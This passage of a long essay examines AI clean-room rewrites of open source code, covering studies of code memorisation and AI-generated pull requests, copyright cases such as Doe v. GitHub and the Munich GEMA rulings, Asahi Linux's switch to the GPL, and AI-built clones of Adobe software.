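That is a fair description of how Tailwind earned its money, but it fits many maintainers badly. Someone on a salary to maintain a library gets paid whether or not users read the documentation. Someone who wrote a tool for personal use or for fun still gets those benefits, and the model leaves out such motives. Koren and colleagues do calculate that, to keep the number of developers steady, 84 percent of the total reward would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software. They think actual funding from companies and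 foundations falls well short of that. They propose that AI companies pay maintainers according to use, much as Spotify pays musicians.

Some of the model's numbers are also rough, so the direction of its result is more believable than the 70 percent figure. The paper borrows a value from a study of video games and consoles because nobody had measured how readily programmers swap one package for another.

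The model doesn't include clones, since its AI agents still use the original packages. People who buy clones would reward the maintainer as little as the model's AI users do, so cloning would make the maintainer's position worse. The effect on users is less clear. In the model, a shortage of shared packages is harmful because new software needs them. If agents can write a good date converter whenever somebody wants one, a shortage of date converters matters much less.

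### Are people still contributing?

A decline in contributions might first appear as fewer pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) examined 294 popular projects with more than two million pull requests and issues from 2023 to 2025. It used the first two years to predict what 2025 would have looked like without the spread of AI tools, then compared the prediction with what happened.

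Projects received 6.8 percent more pull requests than predicted, or about 520 extra a week, and accepted a slightly smaller share of them. The drop was much larger for people who contributed to a project only once, whose acceptance rate was 18 percent lower than predicted. Reports of bugs and other issues fell by 8 percent, but that figure is unreliable because the same method also found an effect on issues in 2024, when there shouldn't have been one.

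The method can't separate the effect of AI from that of anything else that changed in 2025, and Afroz and colleagues didn't identify which pull requests AI had written. Their data also end a month before the FOSDEM talk. The data don't cover clones, but they are evidence against the simple claim that AI makes people stop contributing. Projects are short of reviewers for what people send them. In January 2026 curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its six-year programme of rewards for reported security flaws, because AI-written reports had cut the share of valid ones from about one in six to one in 20 or 30.

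*From Conversation to Contribution* gives a healthier picture, but the two studies looked at different situations. AI helps when maintainers use it on code they know, but it is a burden when strangers use it on a famous project they don't understand. Metabase (2026), which makes open source data analysis software, argues that AI is also turning up more security flaws everywhere, and that a company can pay someone to deal with them at four on a Saturday morning, while a volunteer has to get up and do it themselves.

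A rise in pull requests today is also compatible with Koren's long-run prediction. Someone who sends one AI-written change to fill out a CV adds to the count without becoming a maintainer. Projects traditionally found their maintainers among newcomers who made mistakes, got advice and stayed. A mentor quoted by Afroz and colleagues used to enjoy reviewing such first attempts but now felt like someone doing "free work for robots". In the researchers' survey of 229 people who work on open source, 62 percent said they were likely to make contributors explain their plans or get permission before a review. That saves time but also puts off some of the beginners a project will need later.

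A few projects have gone further. Asahi Linux changed its licence in November 2026, and decomp.dev, a volunteer community that rebuilt the source code of video games, announced its closure in October. Two cases are too few to show a trend, and the older reasons for leaving were already common. Sonar's *Maintainer burnout is real* lists what drove maintainers in Tidelift's 2023 survey to quit or think about it: 51 percent had lost interest, 44 percent were burning out and 38 percent, up from 32 percent in the previous survey, said the pay wasn't worth it. A clone could plausibly make any of these problems worse, but nobody seems to have asked maintainers since March whether that has happened.

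## The dispute over AI models trained on copyrighted code

Programmers were fighting AI companies over open source code years before Malus. In November 2022, a group of them sued OpenAI, Microsoft and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, the largest host of open source projects, over a coding assistant that the companies had trained on public code hosted there. Many people saw Malus as a continuation of that fight. Futurism presented it that way, and so did the person who posted 404 Media's article on PieFed.

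Malus keeps its second agent from seeing the original package during the job. But the agent runs on a language model, and the model's developer probably trained it on that package along with most other public code. Phoenix would have had a similar problem if it had hired a programmer who had read IBM's listings the year before, even if the programmer had no access to them during the job.

Some of Malus's critics think the training alone rules out a clean room, while defenders of AI rewrites say only the finished code matters. Meredith Rose, a copyright lawyer at Public Knowledge, worries instead that even a lawful rewrite can upset a balance that used to depend on human labour.

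### What training does to a clean room

The facts support people who say that Malus isn't a real clean room. Phoenix could prove that its programmer had nothing to copy from, but nobody can prove that about a model trained on much of the world's public code. Phalus's logs record what passed between its two agents, but not what the second one had already learned.

A company that buys a rewrite therefore lacks much of the evidence that a clean room is supposed to produce. But to win a lawsuit, the package's author would still have to show that the new code is too similar to the old code.

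A 1976 music case shows why that matters. A federal judge found that George Harrison had copied the Chiffons' hit "He's So Fine" in "My Sweet Lord". The judge accepted that Harrison hadn't done it deliberately, but copying from a half-forgotten memory still counted. The absence of the original file from the second conversation is therefore no defence for Malus. But Harrison lost because the two tunes were nearly the same. He had heard thousands of other songs, and their owners had no claim on everything he wrote afterwards.

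One PieFed commenter under 404 Media's article thought they did have such a claim, at least for software. The commenter argued that the GPL requires derivative works to stay under the GPL, and that AI companies train their models on GPL code. Because a model's output derives from its training data, the commenter reasoned, all of that output must be either under the GPL or infringing.

This argument misuses the word "derives". In copyright law, a derivative work has to take protected expression from a particular earlier work, so a model's output isn't derivative just because it depends in some sense on training. A recipe for lentil soup contains nothing from chardet, even if the model that wrote it was trained on chardet. The commenter added that the argument is strongest when someone asks a model to replicate a work from its training data. That is a much better point, because the specification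 then makes the model more likely to reproduce what it memorized of that work.

### How much code models remember

*LiCoEval*, a paper that Xu, Gao and colleagues presented at a software engineering conference in 2025, measured how often models reproduce existing code from memory. The researchers asked 14 models to write code that already existed in open source projects, then counted the answers that were "strikingly similar" to the existing code, meaning too close to have plausibly been written independently. For the best models, between 0.88 and 2.01 percent of answers were strikingly similar. Most models also failed to give the right licence for the code they had reproduced, especially if it was copyleft.

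Even a rate of one or two percent adds up across a package with many functions. If an agent writes 100 functions at those rates, and each is an independent draw, the chance that at least one is strikingly similar to existing code is between 59 and 87 percent. This is only a rough guide, because a Malus specification gives the agent different cues from those in the test. It suggests that a buyer should check every function rather than trust an average similarity score for the whole package.

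In *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025), Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi tested models on code they were likely to have memorised. They gave a model the beginning of each sample and checked whether it continued with the original text. StarCoder2-15B, a freely available coding model, did so for 54.9 percent of the samples. After further training on other material, the figure fell to 23.5 percent. These figures are closer to a worst case than to the share of all public code the model had memorised, because the researchers chose samples they expected to be easy to extract.

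Licence text was among the material the model reproduced best, presumably because the same few licences appear at the top of millions of files. Together the two studies suggest that a model can reproduce the GPL and still fail to attach it to the code it covers.

Fame also makes a large difference, and the clearest evidence comes from books. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested passages of about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). They gave a model the first half of each passage and calculated how likely it was to produce the second half exactly. For Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the likelihood was above 50 percent for 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book. That share was only 0.13 percent for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who is the first-named plaintiff in one of the main lawsuits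 against Meta.

Left-pad is about as famous among code packages as Harry Potter is among novels. Many articles about the 2016 breakdown printed all 11 lines, so a model may well have memorized them. But copyright probably gives such a simple routine little or no protection, so verbatim recall of a very small, famous package is likely and probably harmless. An obscure package like datefix, the imaginary date converter, contains more that copyright could protect, but a model is less likely to reproduce it word for word. The risky packages are famous ones that are also large enough to contain creative choices, such as lodash.

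Both code studies tested models that are old by the standards of December 2026. They also looked mainly for matching text, but a model can remember a program in other ways. When Blanchard asked Claude about chardet, it got the general design right and several details wrong. A rewrite based on such memory might pass every text comparison and still follow the original program's structure.

### Doe v. GitHub

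The second view on Malus is that if a model can reproduce code from its training data, a court should look at the output. Fontana took this view of chardet when he noted that nobody had identified any surviving protected expression. American judges mostly start with the output too. This approach works better when both programs are public than when the clone is hidden in a closed product.

The programmers who sued GitHub gave examples in their complaint of Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, allegedly reproducing their code "essentially verbatim" without their names or licences. They relied on section 1202 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). The section forbids removing or altering "copyright management information", which includes an author's name, a copyright notice and licence terms.

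That was a clever choice for open source. Few volunteers register their work with the Copyright Office, which American authors normally have to do before they can sue for infringement. Courts have generally not required registration for section 1202 claims. The statute provides damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so a successful claim would have made it expensive to ignore attribution.

It failed on 16 September 2026 in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Miller (2026), in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, wrote for three judges that Copilot creates new works that never had this information, rather than removing it from a copy of an existing work. The court did find that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of harm to bring the case.

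The programmers also argued on appeal that the companies had removed notices when they prepared the training data. The court refused to consider this argument because the programmers hadn't properly raised it earlier. *US District Court Decision in AI's Favor Worries Open-Source Developers* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that the "complaint is not about training. It just isn't." Someone could still try the argument again with a complaint that properly raises it.

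The ruling almost entirely favors Malus. A maintainer can't win under section 1202 just by showing that a clone lacks the original author's name. According to the passage quoted in CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), even a "similar or derivative work" that lacks the notice isn't enough without facts showing that somebody removed it. Although CCIA is a technology industry group that filed a brief supporting the companies, it accepts that AI-written code can still infringe copyright and that close similarity can be circumstantial evidence of removal.

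If an agent opens datefix, deletes the volunteer's notice and saves the rest under a new name, that counts as removal under section 1202. If it instead translates datefix into another programming language and never writes a notice, the volunteer may still have a good infringement claim but probably has no claim under section 1202. Working only from a specification carries even less legal risk.

The ruling split people who are usually on the same side. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, celebrated it. The foundation, a digital rights group that has long supported open source, had filed a joint brief with Public Knowledge, where Rose works. It objected that the programmers wanted to stretch a narrow rule into a new kind of copyright liability. Besides AI companies, a volunteer who wrote a program resembling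 somebody else's could have faced the same claim for leaving out a name.

Two claims for breach of contract are still before the district court. Duane O'Brien, the new executive director of the Open Source Initiative, told Vaughan-Nichols that the appeals court hadn't decided whether the companies honoured the developers' licences. Karen Sandler, who runs the Software Freedom Conservancy, warned, "It's very easy to overread this decision." The programmers can also ask the Supreme Court to take the case; the usual deadline is 15 December.

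The contract claims could matter more for rewrites than the DMCA claim did, because a contract could in principle forbid reimplementing a program. But the standard licences don't forbid it, and a contract wouldn't bind a company that never agreed to it.

### McQuaid's charge against the AI companies

Mike McQuaid, the Homebrew developer, blames AI companies for the legal theory behind Malus as well as for the technology. He told 404 Media that the approach of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had "arguably" made it inevitable. In his account, they treat the whole internet as training data and then claim that the output is "a new, unencumbered work".

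He said this in April, and in September the Ninth Circuit accepted something very like the first half of that claim. The companies won because Copilot's output was a new work for the purposes of section 1202. PayAuthors' *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited the ruling the next day against music publishers who were suing over song lyrics. However, the court did not say that the output was unencumbered, and a new work can still infringe copyright.

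McQuaid is less convincing about where the theory came from. The rule that lets anyone rewrite a program from its ideas is more than a century older than ChatGPT, and the BIOS makers relied on it without any theory about training. If every court had ruled against AI companies on training, a person could still have written a specification of lodash and paid someone else to implement it. The AI companies made this cheap, and a ruling against training might have made it more expensive again. On that reading, McQuaid has a point about the tools rather than the law.

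### Bartz, Kadrey and the question of scale

The best-known American rulings on training are about books. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup decided *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case in which Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports that he found training was fair use but building pirate libraries was not.

Anthropic then settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. A new judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to AP (2026). The settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had filed claims for about 91 percent of them. Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026) calls it the largest known settlement of an American copyright case. Because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed Alsup's view of training.

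Volunteers are unlikely to receive a similar payment. The settlement compensated authors for piracy, and there is no need to pirate code that its authors have published for anyone to download. The settlement also covered only books with registered copyrights, and most open source code isn't registered.

Programmers may have a weaker case against training than novelists do. A novelist who never licensed a book can object to any copy of it, so the AI company needs fair use as a defence. An open source developer has already given everyone permission to copy. Version 3 of the GPL lets people make and run copies without conditions as long as they don't pass them on, and the MIT licence requires only that copies keep the notice. An AI company could argue that the licence itself covers the copies it made for training. That argument is harder to make if the finished model contains some of the code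 and the company distributes the model.

Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* two days after Alsup's decision, but for different reasons. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) summarises the result as fair use on a record with no evidence of market harm. Chhabria thought that training on books would often be unlawful, because a model can flood the market with competing works. The 13 authors lost largely because they hadn't produced evidence of that harm. Chhabria also rejected Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching schoolchildren to write, because no schoolchild can produce endless competing books with almost no effort.

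This is the closest a judgment has come to Rose's argument about human labour. Chhabria could consider scale because fair use requires a judge to weigh the effect on the market.

Fair use is a defence to copying. If a rewrite contains none of the original's protected expression, no defence is needed, and a judge never considers the rewrite's effect on the market. Rose's concern can therefore influence a case against the company that trained the model much more easily than a case against the company that bought the clone.

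A maintainer who wanted to use Chhabria's reasoning would also need evidence of harm. Someone who sells private licences to a GPL package could show which customers switched to an AI rewrite. A volunteer who gives a package away under the MIT licence has no sales to lose. Lost credit and fewer contributors are real losses, but they would be hard to present to a judge as damage to a market.

*Kadrey* is still in court. In June 2026 the authors asked Chhabria for permission to appeal his fair-use ruling, and Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that they pointed to conflicting decisions by other judges. Van der Sar's *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* describes the authors' claim, still before the court in September, that Meta shared pirated books with other people while downloading them through BitTorrent.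 That claim has no obvious bearing on code, but a Ninth Circuit ruling on fair use would affect disputes over code.

### The Munich rulings

A German court has gone further and treated the model itself as a copy. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs and won in the Munich regional court in November 2025. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT produce the lyrics almost word for word. The court concluded from this that the model contained the lyrics, though only as numbers spread across its parameters, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law. It held OpenAI, not the users who typed the prompts, responsible for the output.

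On 31 July 2026 the same court largely sided with GEMA against Suno, a company whose AI generates songs. According to Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026), whether the AI stores the songs was a central question in that case too. Neither ruling is final. The OpenAI judgment was under appeal when the court decided the Suno case, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), an article on the German music site laut.de.

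If the reasoning survives, it would support the argument that a trained model can't be clean, because the second agent would already contain a copy of the package. That copy would also lack a proper notice, so the permission in the MIT licence might not cover it. A maintainer would still have to show that the model contains the code, as GEMA did with the lyrics. That should be possible for left-pad or parts of lodash, but much harder for datefix. The natural defendant would be the model's developer, so the ruling wouldn't automatically make a Malus customer liable for a clone that reproduces none of the memorised code.

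German maintainers have some reason for optimism. They don't have to register their work before suing, and in 2004 the Munich court was among the first anywhere to enforce the GPL. But other European judges may disagree with the Munich court about models. A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London found that an image generator was not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it, because it didn't store them.

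### Who owns a rewrite

Whether anyone owns the copyright in a rewrite is a separate question from whether the rewrite infringes somebody else's. The main American case on ownership is *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture and named his AI system as its only author. A federal appeals court ruled against him in March 2025 because the Copyright Act requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, the day Blanchard released chardet 7.0.0.

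The Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case soon came up in an online thread about chardet. The developer who started the thread, posting as Foxboron, wrote that American law was now getting a precedent. The appeals court had already set that precedent, and the refusal left it in place without adding to it, since the justices turn down most cases without judging whether the lower court was right.

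Another developer in the thread, scy, saw why this doesn't settle the chardet dispute. If someone converts a copyrighted song from MP3 to another audio format, AAC, the conversion isn't creative, so nobody gets a new copyright in the AAC file. Publishing that file without permission is still infringement. Similarly, a rewrite of a GPL package could have no owner and still contain protected code from the original. Foxboron replied that nobody in the chardet case was discussing verbatim copies, which was fair, but copying doesn't have to be verbatim to infringe.

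*Thaler* leaves open how much a person has to do to count as the author of something made with AI, because Thaler claimed no creative part in the picture. The U.S. Copyright Office said in January 2025 that prompts alone generally aren't enough, though a person can own what they select, arrange or change. Under that approach, Blanchard might have a thin claim to the parts of chardet 7 that he shaped closely, but he gave up the practical benefit of any such claim by releasing it under 0BSD. A Malus customer who uploads a list of dependencies and pays $14 contributes nothing creative.

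So the customer probably gets a clone that nobody owns. This hardly matters while the source code stays secret, but if it leaks, a competitor may be able to copy it freely. The "MalusCorp-0" license also grants rights that MalusCorp may not have.

Developers of copyleft software have more to lose. The GPL works only because somebody owns the code and can sue those who break the licence's conditions. If a volunteer has an agent write a new package and publishes it under the GPL, a company may be able to ignore the licence without having the package rewritten. As agents write more code, copyleft could cover less of it, even if Malus sells no more clones.

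### Why nobody has sued over a clean-room rewrite

No court seems to have decided a case about an AI clean-room rewrite, and nobody seems to have filed one.

Money explains part of this. One developer in Foxboron's thread observed that AI companies make deals with the music industry, while no multi-billion-dollar corporation protects open source. GEMA can pay lawyers out of the royalties it collects, and the authors' lawsuit in *Bartz* covered hundreds of thousands of registered books. A maintainer would be suing over one package, which may be unregistered, and possibly over a clone they have never seen. Even if they won, the court might award very little for software they give away.

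Marks & Clerk suggest that developers could consider patents, which can protect what a program does as well as how its code reads, and that open source publishers could put less documentation online, so that an agent has less to build a specification from. The advice may suit a software company with a legal budget. But a patent costs thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a volunteer's weekend project, and anything the volunteer published more than a year ago is usually too old to patent in the United States. Cutting the documentation costs nothing, but it would hurt users who want to know how datefix reads "4/3/26", and it wouldn't stop an agent that can read the source code.

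## Asahi Linux's change of licence in November 2026

In early November 2026, Asahi Linux, a community project that gets the Linux operating system to run on Apple's newer Macs, announced that it was switching from the MIT licence to the GPL. One of its reasons was that people had used AI to disguise copies of its code.

Apple has put its own processors in Macs since 2020, and Asahi Linux describes them as entirely undocumented. The project's contributors therefore work out how the hardware behaves by changing a setting and seeing what happens, or by running macOS and recording what it sends to each component. Then they write drivers, the programs that let an operating system use a piece of hardware.

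This can be very slow. Asahi Linux's *Progress Report* (2026), the post that announced the new licence, gives the example of Thunderbolt, a fast connection for docks and disks. To reset a Thunderbolt controller, macOS changes a few bits in the middle of a memory range that belongs to a different component. The developers took some time to realise that these changes weren't noise. Sven Peter, who wrote the driver, worked on it for nearly five years alongside other parts of the project.

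### Why the project had used MIT

Asahi's developers try to get their drivers into the core of the Linux operating system, the kernel, which is licensed under version 2 of the GPL. Before the change, Asahi Linux's *Copyright policy* asked them to also offer whole drivers under a permissive licence such as MIT, so that users could choose either licence. Code for Asahi's own tools usually had the MIT licence.

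The second licence was mainly for the BSDs, a family of free operating systems whose developers prefer permissive licences and try to keep copyleft code out of their kernels. Asahi also benefited from their work. Mark Kettenis, an OpenBSD developer, wrote drivers for m1n1, the program that starts the Mac before Linux loads, while also writing OpenBSD's drivers for the same machines.

### What the announcement alleged

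Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) quotes the licence passage at length. The developers wrote that they had learned some time earlier of "multiple attempts to exploit our permissive licensing to hijack our work" by people who wanted to replace the project and "aggressively" make money from Linux on Apple's chips. They wrote that in some extreme cases, these people had taken unfinished code from developers' personal forks, which are separate copies of a repository used for experiments, and had either published it without credit or "lazily rewritten" it with an AI model to hide where it came from.

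The passage doesn't name anyone or identify the files, so outsiders can't check the allegations, although the copiers had published their versions and a comparison should be easy. The developers would probably recognise their own code, but a rival working on the same chip would also write some very similar lines.

The news reports went further than the announcement. Prakash's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), on the Linux site It's FOSS, used the word "steal" in its headline, although the developers said the licence had allowed the copying. OpenNET's *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026) blamed the makers of commercial clones, a more specific group than the announcement's "bad faith actors".

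The MIT licence allows closed, commercial and AI-assisted reuse, but anyone who passes on a substantial part of the code must include the copyright notice. The developers were therefore too generous to the copiers when they wrote that the licence "explicitly allows this". A person who stripped the notice from an MIT file had no permission to publish it, and if an unfinished file had no licence yet, the copier had no permission at all.

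They may instead have meant crediting individual contributors by name. Asahi's policy told contributors not to list authors in source files. The notice credits "The Asahi Linux Contributors", and the individual names are in the project's Git history. Someone who copies only the files can comply with the MIT licence without naming the driver's author. The GPL doesn't fix this, because it doesn't require anyone to pass on the Git history either.

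It's FOSS wrote that, as far as its reporter could tell, no major open source project had previously moved to copyleft because of AI-assisted laundering. That may be true, but the developers also objected to plain copying and to commercial rivals, and projects were changing licences for those reasons long before coding agents existed.

### Omarchy's part in it

*Asahi Linux abandonne MIT et adopte pleinement la licence GPL*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, noted in its headline that the announcement came just after the release of Omarchy 4.5. Omarchy, led by the programmer David Heinemeier Hansson (DHH), is a Linux distribution, a ready-to-install version of Linux with a desktop and applications. According to *Omarchy and Omacom Foundation* (Tsai, 2026), Omarchy had $10 million in backing by August from people including the founders of Shopify, Stripe and Cloudflare.

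On 11 September, DHH (2026) announced a team of fifteen to bring Omarchy to Macs, starting with the M1 and M2 models that Asahi already supported. The announcement, *Introducing Omarchy M*, ends, "Let's finish what Asahi started." DHH said AI agents let the team work at a speed that would have seemed absurd a year earlier. One member's job includes maintaining "clean-room implementations", but DHH doesn't explain what these replace or how the team keeps them independent of the original code.

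Omarchy 4.5 followed on 5 November, and news of Asahi's licence change was out by 8 November. Whittaker (2026), in *Omarchy 4.5 Brings Floating Workspaces, Native Apple Silicon Installation*, says the Mac version builds on the drivers and infrastructure of Asahi and others. Whittaker adds that Omarchy provides its own installer, settings and applications, and isn't meant to replace that underlying work.

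This doesn't make Omarchy the culprit. Asahi's developers had learned of the copying "some time ago", so a release from the same week can't have alerted them. The Mac team had been working in public for much longer, and "finish what Asahi started" does sound like a plan to take over. But DHH's post doesn't mention charging for anything, and nobody seems to have shown publicly that Omarchy's team copied code from personal forks or disguised it. Using Asahi's finished drivers isn't wrong, since Asahi's website invites other distributions to do so.

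Other people were also using AI on Asahi's code. In September, Smith (2026), a self-described Asahi fan, shared a story from The Register about an Asahi fork that had adopted AI models and got Linux running on the M4 Mac mini. Smith thought AI was very good at this kind of work but guessed the development would be "fraught long-term". The announcement doesn't name this fork either.

The complaint people made openly about Omarchy was about money. Eve (2026) wrote on Mastodon in September that Asahi had done all the kernel work for the M1 and M2 "while funded by t-shirt sales" and that Omarchy's corporate backers should have paid Asahi instead. The funding claim is slightly exaggerated, since Asahi also takes donations. The complaint is close to Nolan's argument about exploitation, and a licence can't do much about it. The GPL doesn't require users to pay the people who wrote the code.

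*First We Take Manhattan*, an interview published on 10 November (Prakash, 2026), sums up DHH's view of the licence change as "Doesn't matter." Those are the outlet's words rather than a quotation, but they may well be right for Omarchy, because a distribution that publishes its source code can go on using Asahi's drivers under the GPL.

### What the GPL changes

Moving from MIT to the GPL is much easier than the change Blanchard wanted for chardet. Asahi's contributors keep the copyright in their own code, but the MIT licence lets anyone put that code into a GPL project if the notices stay, so the project doesn't have to ask every past contributor for permission. Linuxiac's *Asahi Linux Moves from MIT to GPL Licensing, Expands M3 Support* (2026) reported on 15 November that the move had begun but wasn't complete.

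The new terms apply to new versions. Anyone with an older copy under MIT can keep using, changing and selling it on the old terms. For new code, the duties change roughly like this:

| What a company does with the code | Its duty under MIT | Its duty under the GPL |
|---|---|---|
| Runs it on its own computers | None | None |
| Ships it in a product | Keep the notice | Keep the notices and offer the source code |
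| Ships a modified version | Keep the notice | Offer the modified source code under the GPL |
| Has an AI model paraphrase it file by file, then ships the result | Probably keep the notice | Probably offer the result's source code under the GPL |
| Writes a new driver from facts about the hardware | None | None |

The GPL prevents a company from closing the code it covers but not from charging for it, so It's FOSS was only partly right that nobody can legally build a "closed, paid" distribution on GPL code. A company can charge whatever it likes, although its customers may then give copies away. It can also sell closed applications alongside GPL drivers, so the licence requires it to share its changes to the Asahi developers' code but doesn't prevent the commercial takeover they fear.

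It's FOSS also suggested that copying is easier to spot when a product's source has to be public. This helps when a company complies with the GPL, but the copiers in Asahi's account had already published their versions, and someone who disguises code to hide its origin may not comply.

The GPL is most useful against lazy AI rewrites. If someone gives an agent one of Asahi's files and asks for the same thing in different words, the result is probably a derivative work, and the GPL requires its maker to do much more than include a notice. Asahi also has a firmer claim than many projects will have in future. It forbids AI-generated contributions, so people wrote its code and somebody owns the copyright, whereas it is doubtful that anyone owns the copyright in chardet 7. In explaining the ban, Asahi Linux calls AI models "Slop Generators" and objects to the energy, water and hardware they use,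 among other things.

A reader commenting on the Russian news site linux.org.ru's copy of the story, *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026), asked whether the GPL protects against AI rewriting at all. It doesn't protect against a true clean-room rewrite. An agent could read Peter's Thunderbolt driver and write a specification of which bits reset the controller. Nobody owns that information, because it is a fact about Apple's chip. Peter needed years to build a working driver, but much of what he learned would fit in a few pages, and a second agent could write new code from them.

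Drivers are especially exposed to this. A date converter such as datefix can be organised in many ways, but a driver has to write particular values to particular addresses in a particular order. Much of the similarity between two drivers for the same chip will come from the chip's requirements, as Judge Gray found with the short routines in *NEC v. Intel*.

Asahi itself depends on the freedom to do this. According to its website, its Linux support is legal because it takes no code from macOS and so isn't a derivative work. Its copyright policy calls a textbook clean room a strong defence but "not a legal requirement", and too burdensome for most projects of this kind. Contributors who decompile Apple's software (convert the compiled program back into readable code) must normally write only documentation, which others then use to write the drivers. A copyright rule broad enough to stop clean-room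 rewrites of Asahi's drivers could also let Apple stop Asahi.

The GPL also won't cover everything Asahi's developers write. Their driver for the M3's graphics chip is meant for Mesa, a shared graphics project that mostly uses the MIT licence, and their policy has been to follow the licence of each project they contribute to. The change does little about another of their complaints, the "insatiable appetite of frontier AI labs" for training data. If labs don't need permission to train on public code, they don't need it for GPL code.

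The BSD developers did nothing wrong, but they are the people most likely to obey the new licence. OpenBSD can keep relying on m1n1 to start on these Macs, because m1n1 is a separate program and its licence doesn't spread to the system it starts. But OpenBSD can't copy Asahi's new GPL drivers into its kernel and keep the kernel under permissive terms. Its developers will have to use the old MIT versions or write their own drivers using what they learn about the hardware from the new ones, which is the kind of rewriting the GPL can't stop.

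### Wine in 2002

Linuxiac and OpenNET both compare the change to Wine's move from the MIT licence to the LGPL in 2002. Wine runs Windows programs on other systems. OpenNET attributes that move to closed forks, fragmentation and the wish to get improvements back. The best-known fork was WineX, which the company TransGaming sold to people who wanted to play Windows games on Linux. TransGaming had taken Wine's code legally and kept some of its own improvements closed.

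The new licence didn't apply to the code TransGaming already had, so the company went on selling a product based on it, but it could no longer add Wine's latest work to a closed version. The product, by then named Cedega, shut down in 2011. Wine is still being developed, and companies that sell software based on it have contributed a great deal of code. The licence wasn't the only reason, but under it a closed fork fell a little further behind with each Wine release unless its owner paid programmers to duplicate the work.

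Asahi could benefit in the same way, because Apple keeps bringing out new chips and the old MIT code will age quickly. But a rival can now keep up at a lower cost than TransGaming could, because agents can do much of the work of rewriting each improvement, which TransGaming had to pay people to do. Omarchy's team also does original research on the M4 and newer chips, so it may not need Asahi's future code as badly as TransGaming needed Wine's.

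### Other defences against AI rewriting

Some developers would rather write a licence that mentions AI directly. The volunteer behind datefix could add a sentence to the MIT licence forbidding anyone to train a model on the code. Datefix would then no longer be open source, because the Open Source Initiative's definition doesn't allow a licence to rule out particular uses. Nobody could combine it with GPL code and distribute the result, since the GPL forbids extra restrictions. If a court decides that training is fair use, an AI company wouldn't need the licence and could ignore the new sentence, unless it had separately agreed to it as a contract.

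A gentler version lets companies train on the code but extends copyleft to the model. Grant Shanklin, Luciano Floridi and other academics proposed this in 2025 as the Contextual Copyleft AI licence. A company that trained a model on datefix would have to release the model under copyleft terms. This fits the spirit of open source better than a ban, though the Open Source Initiative doesn't seem to have approved the licence. Like a ban, the licence is weak if training is fair use. Even if training isn't fair use, a company that wants to keep its model closed can leave datefix out of the training data.

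Both ideas are aimed at companies that train models, but Malus's customers don't. An agent can also rewrite datefix from its documentation even if the package was never in the training data.

Withholding the tests would make the rewrite itself harder. Tests check that a program gives the right output for many different inputs, so an agent can use them to work out what to build and when it has finished. Blanchard's thousands of test files were a large part of why Claude could replace chardet in five days. SQLite, a database that runs on almost every phone, has kept one of its main test suites private since well before coding agents existed, but its code is in the public domain and anyone may use it. A project can keep its tests private and remain open source, because the definition of open source requires the program's source code but not its tests.

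Outside contributors can't check their own changes properly if a project's tests are private. In February 2026 the developers of tldraw, a drawing library whose code is public but whose licence isn't open source, proposed moving their tests to a private repository. They later said the proposal had been more of a joke and that the move would slow them down. A rival can also write new tests by running the original program and recording its output.

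Asahi's developers could prevent copying from personal forks by keeping unfinished work private, but they would lose the help of people who try the code early and report what breaks. They could also send drivers sooner to the kernel's public mailing list, where a dated message shows who wrote the code. They are already starting to do this for other reasons. Their video decoder driver, about 13,000 lines with its related changes, reached the list after barely three months in their own version of the kernel, and they sent the Thunderbolt driver to the list before adding it to their own version.

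## AI clones of commercial software and the closing of decomp.dev

While Asahi's developers were trying to protect open code from AI rewriting, other programmers were using coding agents to rewrite closed code. Commenters on Malus had been proposing this since the spring, and some saw it as an answer to the alarm over Malus, because rewriting would be fair if it could be done to both open and closed code.

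### ArtCraft

Brandon Thomas, an Atlanta developer who runs the company ArtCraft, made the best-known attempt to clone commercial software with AI. In early October 2026 he announced free replacements for seven Adobe programs: Photoshop, Illustrator, Premiere, Lightroom, After Effects, InDesign and Acrobat Pro. He built them with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and released them under the MIT and Apache licences. *ArtCraft* (2026), by the Photoshop teaching site PHLEARN, says the cloning took two weeks. According to TechSpot's *Software is over*, Thomas started because Adobe's cancellation fees annoyed him.

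Thomas calls the programs clean-room replacements. His claim is stronger than Malus's in one respect, because Adobe keeps its source code secret and Claude can't have learned much of it in training. The Computer History Museum has published Photoshop's code, but only for the first version, from 1990. The legal risk is more in the visible parts of the programs, such as the menus and panels. In *Lotus v. Borland* (1995), a federal appeals court held that a spreadsheet's menu commands were a method of operation, which copyright doesn't cover. The Supreme Court then split four to four, so the ruling stood but didn't bind courts elsewhere.

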